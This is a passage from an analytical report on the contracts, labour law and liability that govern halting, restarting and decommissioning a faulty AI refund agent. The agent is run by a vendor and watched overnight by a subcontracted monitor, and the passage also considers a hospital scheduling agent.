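The proposal isn't law yet. According to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, November 20, 2026* (2026), the department sent the final rule for White House review on 13 November and will probably finish it in January 2027. Even if it becomes law, calling an order a safety measure may not be enough. A separate rule that the department announced on 19 November covers whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026) quotes its warning that detailed instructions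 on how, when or where to work may indicate control "even if described as promoting health or safety".

Google's disputes with its contractors' staff show what closer control looks like. In 2019 Google hired employees of the contractor Cognizant to work on YouTube Music. Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test (2)* reports that a labour board official found Google had the direct control over them that the strict standard requires. The union's account, Speed Matters' *In a victory for YouTube workers, NLRB finds Alphabet and its subcontractor*, says Google controlled their everyday tasks, performance evaluations, benefits and timecards, among other things. The board agreed with the official, but a federal appeals court later vacated the board's ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule (1)*.

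Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling (1)* (2026) reported that the board ruled against Google again in April 2026, this time over writers and design analysts at Accenture Flex. Google denies that it directly employs these workers, and Bloomberg Law's *Google's Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) reported later that month that the Ninth Circuit would decide the dispute. The control at issue in the Cognizant case was part of the working day, so it compares poorly with an occasional phone call about a faulty agent.

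The board's rule may change, however. A union is arguing before the D.C. Circuit that a client's reserved right to control workers should be enough to make it a joint employer, even if it never uses that right (Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal, *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule*). *DC Circ. Judges Shred NLRB's Joint Employer Formula* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two judges at the 16 November hearing criticised the board for leaving out powers that firms reserve but haven't exercised, and that the court may strike the rule down.

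A contract that let the parcel company "direct monitoring staff on all safety matters" would then be risky from the day the company signed it. A right to have the refunds halted is much narrower. The subcontractor can reduce the risk further by changing its policy to require monitors to carry out any verified halt order from the parcel company. A monitor who obeys the duty manager is then also following their own employer's policy.

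### Taking a worker off the account

The urgent problem is that the monitor who reconnected the agent might do it again tonight. The parcel company can immediately close the monitor's account on its platform, and the vendor can cancel the spare credential. Neither step requires a decision about the monitor's job, which can wait. If nobody else is on shift, the parcel company should also halt refunds until a replacement arrives, because otherwise the agent would run unwatched.

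The subcontractor should decide whether the monitor loses pay, moves to another client or keeps their job, after the hearing its policy promises. Once the monitor no longer has access to the agent, waiting a week for the hearing doesn't put any more refunds at risk.

American labour rules make a similar distinction. Under the National Labor Relations Board's rule, a client that bars another firm's employee from its premises or from working under a contract is not exercising direct control over that person's discharge or discipline. The same is true of a client that reports misconduct and leaves the decision to the employer.

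The Department of Labor's proposal illustrates the difference with two restaurants that use cleaning companies. One restaurant asks its cleaning company to dismiss a cleaner who ignored instructions about customer safety. The company agrees, but it refused a similar request the week before, so the decision is its own and the restaurant isn't a joint employer. The other restaurant is a joint employer because its official assigns the cleaners' tasks through the day, gives hands-on instructions and records their hours, and the cleaning company agrees without question every time the restaurant asks it to hire or fire somebody.

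The parcel company should therefore give its reasons and leave the subcontractor free to refuse. Under the direct undertaking, those reasons can't include a halt made in good faith.

### Full override, veto and an override limited to halting

Under a full override, the operator's safety orders about the agent or the contractor's systems or staff prevail over any contractor policy. Under a contractor veto, the contractor's policy prevails until the contractor agrees to an exception. Under a limited override, the operator can order a halt, which overrides conflicting policies only as far as the halt requires. The firms review the order afterwards.

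| Conflict | Full override | Contractor veto | Override limited to halting, with later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The access policy denies the monitor permission to stop the agent | The operator can demand any access it considers necessary, even to systems that other clients share | The monitor waits for approval | The monitor uses an account that can only halt this agent |
| Only the monitor's own manager may give instructions | The operator may direct the monitor on any safety matter | The monitor waits for the manager | The monitor obeys a verified halt order, and all other instructions go through the manager |
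| The operator wants a worker taken off the account | The operator takes the worker off the account and can overrule the promised hearing | The worker keeps their access until the contractor agrees | The operator closes the worker's access to its platform, and the contractor decides the rest after a hearing |

The veto performs worst in the refund example. If approval takes an hour, the veto costs €22,800 over the ten alerts described earlier, compared with €10,500 for either kind of override. It also doesn't prevent a worker who has already reconnected the agent once from doing so again. A veto is justified where a halt would also stop other clients' agents, because without one the parcel company would be deciding for businesses that never gave it that authority.

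A full override would stop the bad refunds no sooner than a limited one, because the monitor presses the same button at 02:13 in both cases. The extra powers would let the parcel company access systems that other clients share, direct another firm's employees and decide who keeps their shift. Those powers would create most of the risk to other clients and most of the joint-employment risk.

The limited override still lets an operator leave the agent halted for weeks while the review continues. Requiring the operator to explain the halt within one working day would at least give the vendor something to contest.

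The review should judge the order by what the duty manager and the monitor knew at 02:10. With a threshold of 16%, a halt can be correct even if the agent turns out to be fine, and this could be true of most halts in a year. If the reviewers treat each of these as an error, monitors will start waiting until they are certain. The override was supposed to prevent that delay, which costs €133 a minute.

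The limited override needs one change for the hospital. A monitor's suspicion justifies a freeze, which overrides the contractor's policies just as a halt to refunds does. A complete shutdown needs an order from the nurse in charge, and the vendor should be able to delay it only long enough to say which tasks have to stop first.

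## Who may restart the agent, remove it for good and pay for a mistaken stop

A 16% chance of a fault is enough to justify halting the refund agent, but it is too high for anyone to start the agent again. A faulty agent pays out €8,000 an hour. Keeping a sound one idle costs the parcel company about €400 an hour, if each of the 200 delayed refunds costs €2 in complaints and phone calls. Let q be the probability that the halted agent is still faulty. Restarting now is cheaper than waiting another hour when

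q × €8,000 < (1 − q) × €400

which means when q is below about 5%. The threshold for a halt is higher because halting a sound agent adds €1,100 for an engineer's work. Once the agent has stopped, the firms have to pay the engineer either way.

So a halt has to be quick and can rest on suspicion, while a restart can wait for evidence. That is why the US offshore rule lets any worker stop dangerous work but leaves the decision to resume to one person. Separating the two rights also protects the night monitor. If the vendor calls at 02:30 and asks for the agent to be restarted, the monitor can truthfully say that someone else makes that decision.

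### What a restart decision needs

None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. He contrasts them with aviation. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban twenty months later, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. After two batteries failed on Boeing 787s in January 2013, airlines had to modify the battery system before flying the aircraft again.

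Neither grounding order set a return date. The aircraft could fly again once the danger was gone, even if the accident investigation was unfinished. The same standard would suit the refund agent. If a badly worded line in the refund policy caused the mistakes, and the agent handles the same claims correctly after the vendor rewrites it, the agent could restart before anyone explains why the model misread the original.

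The information needed for a restart is spread across several firms.

| Needed for a restart | Who holds it | What the parcel company should obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | The vendor has the program and its settings, and the laboratory knows whether the model has changed | A test that reproduces the fault and shows that the fix works |
| The effects | The payment company has the payments, and the depots know which parcels were lost | A list of refunds to recover and records to correct |
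| The evidence | The subcontractor has the alerts and the monitoring log | A complete copy within an hour of the halt |
| The decision | One named manager at the parcel company, or a deputy | The vendor's written confirmation that the agent is fit to run |

The subcontractor's log is the easiest of these to lose. Suppose its system deletes alerts after seven days and the investigation begins on the eighth. The parcel company may have no contract that lets it demand the log, and the vendor may delay asking for it if it shows that the vendor ignored a warning. The subcontractor may not want to share it either if its monitor missed the first alert. The contracts should therefore require the subcontractor to suspend deletion as soon as anyone halts the agent, and to send copies to the parcel company and the vendor before anyone knows whose mistakes the log shows.

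The AI Act may not fill this gap, because once its high-risk duties apply, the parcel company will have to keep the courier agent's automatic logs only if they are under its control. Perez also recommends keeping essential records where the agent can't alter them. If the monitoring log is missing, the manager can still compare the payments with the depots' reports, but should restart the agent only if a person approves each refund.

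The manager should work for the parcel company because the refunds go out in its name. The vendor should be able to refuse a restart it considers unsafe. A restart therefore needs both firms to agree, although any one of three people can halt refunds. If a depot confirms at 02:20 that a fire destroyed the parcels, the manager and the vendor's engineer can agree within minutes to resume. If neither the manager nor the deputy is on call, the agent stays idle until 08:00, which costs roughly €2,300, so it may be worth paying someone to be available.

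After a real fault, the firms can bring the agent back in stages, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 on 30 June and 1 July 2026. An employee could approve the first fifty refunds, and the platform could then limit the agent to fifty an hour for a day. If the fix is incomplete, the employee will probably notice before the agent has refunded much money.

Until the manager decides, someone has to make sure the agent stays halted. Perez recounts that in July 2013 a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The air brakes lost pressure, the hand brakes couldn't hold the train, and it rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people. The agent's halt could lapse in a similar way, because the monitor's emergency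 access lasts fifteen minutes and a careless programmer might make the suspension expire with it.

A halt can also last too long. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A court blocked it because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government issued a second order to the same effect. According to Perez, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the spill may explain part of this. A small vendor could lose its income while a client postpones a decision. The contract could give the parcel company ten working days to restart the agent, begin removing it, or extend the halt and explain why in writing.

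### How to remove the agent

The parcel company can end the agent's work on its own platform, but only the vendor can delete the program, and the vendor will probably keep selling it to other clients. The firms therefore have to remove whatever lets the program act for the parcel company.

The Australian government's AI technical standard, from the Digital Transformation Agency, sets out how government agencies must shut down an AI system. *Statement 40* requires an agency to define what it is shutting down and why, analyse the effects on its operations, and tell everyone affected. *Statement 41* requires it to keep compliance records, disable the system's dedicated computing resources, wipe or reassign equipment, and end cloud services without leaving data behind. *Decommission*, an addendum on agents, extends these requirements to each agent's processes, memory, data, tools and logs.

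IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* says the standard covers both vendors' products and systems that agencies build themselves. Dundas Lawyers, an Australian law firm, adds that agencies must include the standard's requirements in their supplier contracts. But these shutdown rules apply only to the agency and don't assign tasks to particular suppliers. For the refund agent, the work could be divided as follows.

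1. The parcel company lists everything that depends on the agent, with help from the vendor and the subcontractor. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days of activity, including its dealings with other agents. An audit of that length could miss a task that runs once a quarter, so the vendor should also check the schedule.
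2. The parcel company transfers the work to employees, a fixed rule or another agent. It tells customers and depots about any change that affects them, and gives the new arrangement a trial while the old agent can still return.
3. The vendor stops the agent from taking new claims, cancels its scheduled tasks and deletes any saved requests. The payment company cancels batches that it has already received. The vendor does the same for the second agent if that agent is leaving too, and otherwise tells it to stop accepting work from the first.
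4. Each firm that issued a credential revokes it, and the parcel company keeps the list. The payment company revokes the payment key, the laboratory or the vendor revokes the model key, and the parcel company revokes access to its platform. This is easier if each agent has its own key, as Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends.
5. The parcel company closes the agent's accounts on its platform, and the vendor closes those it opened elsewhere. Both also look for settings that make one system trust another's log-ins. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight gives the example of a Google Cloud setting that accepts credentials from Microsoft's Entra.
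6. The vendor and the subcontractor send the parcel company the records it needs to keep, and the parcel company checks that it can open them.
7. The vendor deletes the agent's memory and the parcel company's data, then wipes or reassigns the machines. The subcontractor removes the agent from its dashboard and deletes its own copies.
8. The subcontractor confirms in writing that it holds no working copy, key or saved password, and obtains the same confirmation from any firm it hired. The parcel company then tries the old credentials and watches the payment records for a month.

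The records have to be copied (step six) before the machines are wiped (step seven). Pocknell describes a clean-up so thorough that it is "almost as if the agent never existed", which would be a problem if a customer complained about a refund six months later. The Australian addendum lists logs among the things to remove or repurpose, but the main standard requires agencies to keep compliance records. Copying the records first lets an agency follow both documents.

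Bourgault advises companies to deactivate an agent without fully removing it, and to archive its prompts and other settings in case they need it back. That makes sense during the trial in the second step. After the trial, the archive should contain no valid credentials, because an agent archived with a working payment key has been halted but not removed.

The subcontractor's written confirmation is weaker evidence than the tests, because a former monitor may have a password in a notebook without the subcontractor knowing. That password won't work if the parcel company has closed the account.

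### Who pays for a late stop

Perez says a law on stopping AI must settle who is liable for late and wrongful stops, but he doesn't propose a rule. For now, liability depends on the firms' contracts and on general law.

Suppose the contracts require the monitor to halt refunds within three minutes of the trigger, but the monitor is asleep and the agent pays €48,000 in mistaken refunds by 08:00. Ignoring the few minutes before the trigger, stopping on time would still have cost €400, so the delay caused a loss of €47,600. Contract damages normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The parcel company could therefore claim €47,600 from the vendor, less whatever it could reasonably recover from customers.

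Most commercial contracts cap such claims, often at a year's fees. If the vendor's cap is €30,000, the subcontractor's is €10,000, and customers return nothing, the loss is divided as follows.

| Firm | What happens | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel company | loses €48,000 and recovers €30,000 from the vendor | €18,000 |
| Vendor | pays €30,000 and recovers €10,000 from the subcontractor | €20,000 |
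| Subcontractor | pays €10,000 | €10,000 |

The firm whose employee fell asleep pays the least. The parcel company could ask for a separate, higher liability cap for failures to stop the agent, though a small monitoring firm might not be able to pay without insurance. A direct undertaking from the subcontractor would also let the parcel company claim against it, up to an agreed cap.

Without an undertaking, the parcel company would have to claim negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. English and American courts are generally reluctant to let a business recover purely financial losses this way from a firm it has no contract with. They treat physical injury differently, so if the hospital agent delays a patient's dialysis and the patient is harmed because nobody stopped it, the patient may have a negligence claim against any firm that owed them a duty of care.

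In United States v. Carroll Towing, an American case from 1947, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been on board was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if a precaution would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. The court held the barge's owner responsible for part of the loss. The threshold for stopping the agent depends on similar quantities, so a firm that sets a sensible threshold and follows it has a good argument that it took reasonable care, even if it stops the agent too late or needlessly.

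### Who pays for a mistaken stop

Suppose the monitor halts refunds and the depot fire proves real. The mistaken stop costs the parcel company €400 in complaints and the vendor €1,100 for the engineer. If the contracts allow the halt without a reason, nobody is in breach, and each firm bears its own costs unless they have agreed otherwise. If the monitor had no authority to halt refunds, the subcontractor may owe the vendor the €1,100, and perhaps any compensation the vendor must pay for downtime.

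That arrangement gives the parcel company a reason to stop the agent too soon. The contract can correct this by making the parcel company reimburse the vendor's reasonable costs if the agent turns out to be working properly, much as the US stop-work clause lets a contractor claim its extra costs. If the agent is faulty, the vendor pays for its own engineer.

If the vendor instead has to repay every mistaken refund, the parcel company loses nothing by waiting to stop the agent. Legally, though, a claimant generally can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. If a duty manager watched the mistaken refunds for an hour without suspending the agent's account, the company would have trouble recovering that hour's losses.

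### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause to people, even without proof that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from the 9 December originally published.

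The directive wouldn't help the parcel company recover the €48,000. It covers only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury, harm to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It could help a patient whom the hospital agent had injured.

Suppose the vendor starts selling the hospital agent in January 2027, and an update in March makes the agent treat dialysis as less urgent than it is. The directive counts software as a product, so the vendor is a manufacturer. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The vendor has such control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another firm.

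The laboratory may be liable too. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, and a model served over the internet seems to fit that definition. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, and the vendor had authorised the connection, the patient could claim the full amount from either firm. The laboratory could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions.

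The directive probably doesn't cover the night-monitoring firm, because a person watching a screen is not a digital service. But if the firm failed to stop a defective agent in time, the vendor couldn't use that failure to reduce what it owes the patient. The vendor couldn't rely on a liability cap either, because the directive prohibits contract terms that limit the injured person's claim. The firm's liability to the vendor would still be capped at €10,000, so the vendor could owe a patient €200,000 and recover only €10,000. A vendor selling to hospitals therefore has good reason to negotiate a higher cap or buy insurance.

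A kill switch can be relevant to liability. When a court decides whether a product meant to prevent damage is defective, it must consider whether the product failed to prevent that damage. That could apply to a kill switch sold separately that doesn't stop the agent. If the switch works but erases the hospital's schedule, a patient might argue that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

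The patient must normally prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. If the patient presents a plausible case and the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, the court must presume a defect, which the defendant can then try to disprove. Patients can generally bring claims for up to ten years after the product goes on the market, or twenty-five if the injury takes time to appear. The vendor and the hospital should consider those periods when deciding how long to keep a removed agent's records.

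The directive leaves contract claims and fault-based claims to other law. If a monitor carelessly shuts down an agent that was working properly and a patient is hurt, the patient may have to sue for negligence.

### Protection for stops made in good faith

The direct undertaking would protect the monitor from being disciplined or replaced for halting the agent in good faith. The firms could also agree not to claim damages from the monitor or the subcontractor over such a halt.

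The best argument for not making monitors pay for a mistaken stop is that they gain nothing by stopping a faulty agent. If a needless stop could cost them a shift's pay of €300, they would do better to wait until they were certain of a fault. But the firms want them to stop the agent when the chance of a fault is only 16%, which means about five in six stops at that threshold are needless.

Encouraging people to use a stop button can lead them to use it sooner. After the death on the Boston-area escalator, Perez reports, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, it was stopped within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in the fatal accident. News coverage of the death may have helped as much as the campaign.

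The best argument against protection is that someone who never pays for a mistake has less reason to check before acting. Suppose a monitor halts refunds at each of twenty alerts and only one is a real fault. The nineteen needless halts cost €28,500, and the useful one saves €7,600 of the €8,000 that an hour's wait would have cost. A subcontractor with full protection might still halt at every alert, because that is easier than training its staff to recognise real faults. Some people also misuse stops deliberately. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay, although misuse is an offence.

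The railway figures are weak evidence about night monitors, because a passenger can pull an alarm anonymously while the monitor signs in by name. The point about training is more serious, but it concerns the subcontractor, and the firms can protect the monitor without releasing the monitor's employer from liability. The monitor would owe nothing for an honest mistake if they had first done the checks they were trained to do, such as looking at several refunds and the depots' incident reports. The protection would not cover a monitor who halted the agent as a prank or repeatedly skipped those checks.

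The subcontractor would have the same protection if it had trained the monitor and kept the button working. If it had put an untrained person on the shift, it would pay the vendor's costs up to its cap. None of these promises should affect an injured patient's claim, because the patient never agreed to them.
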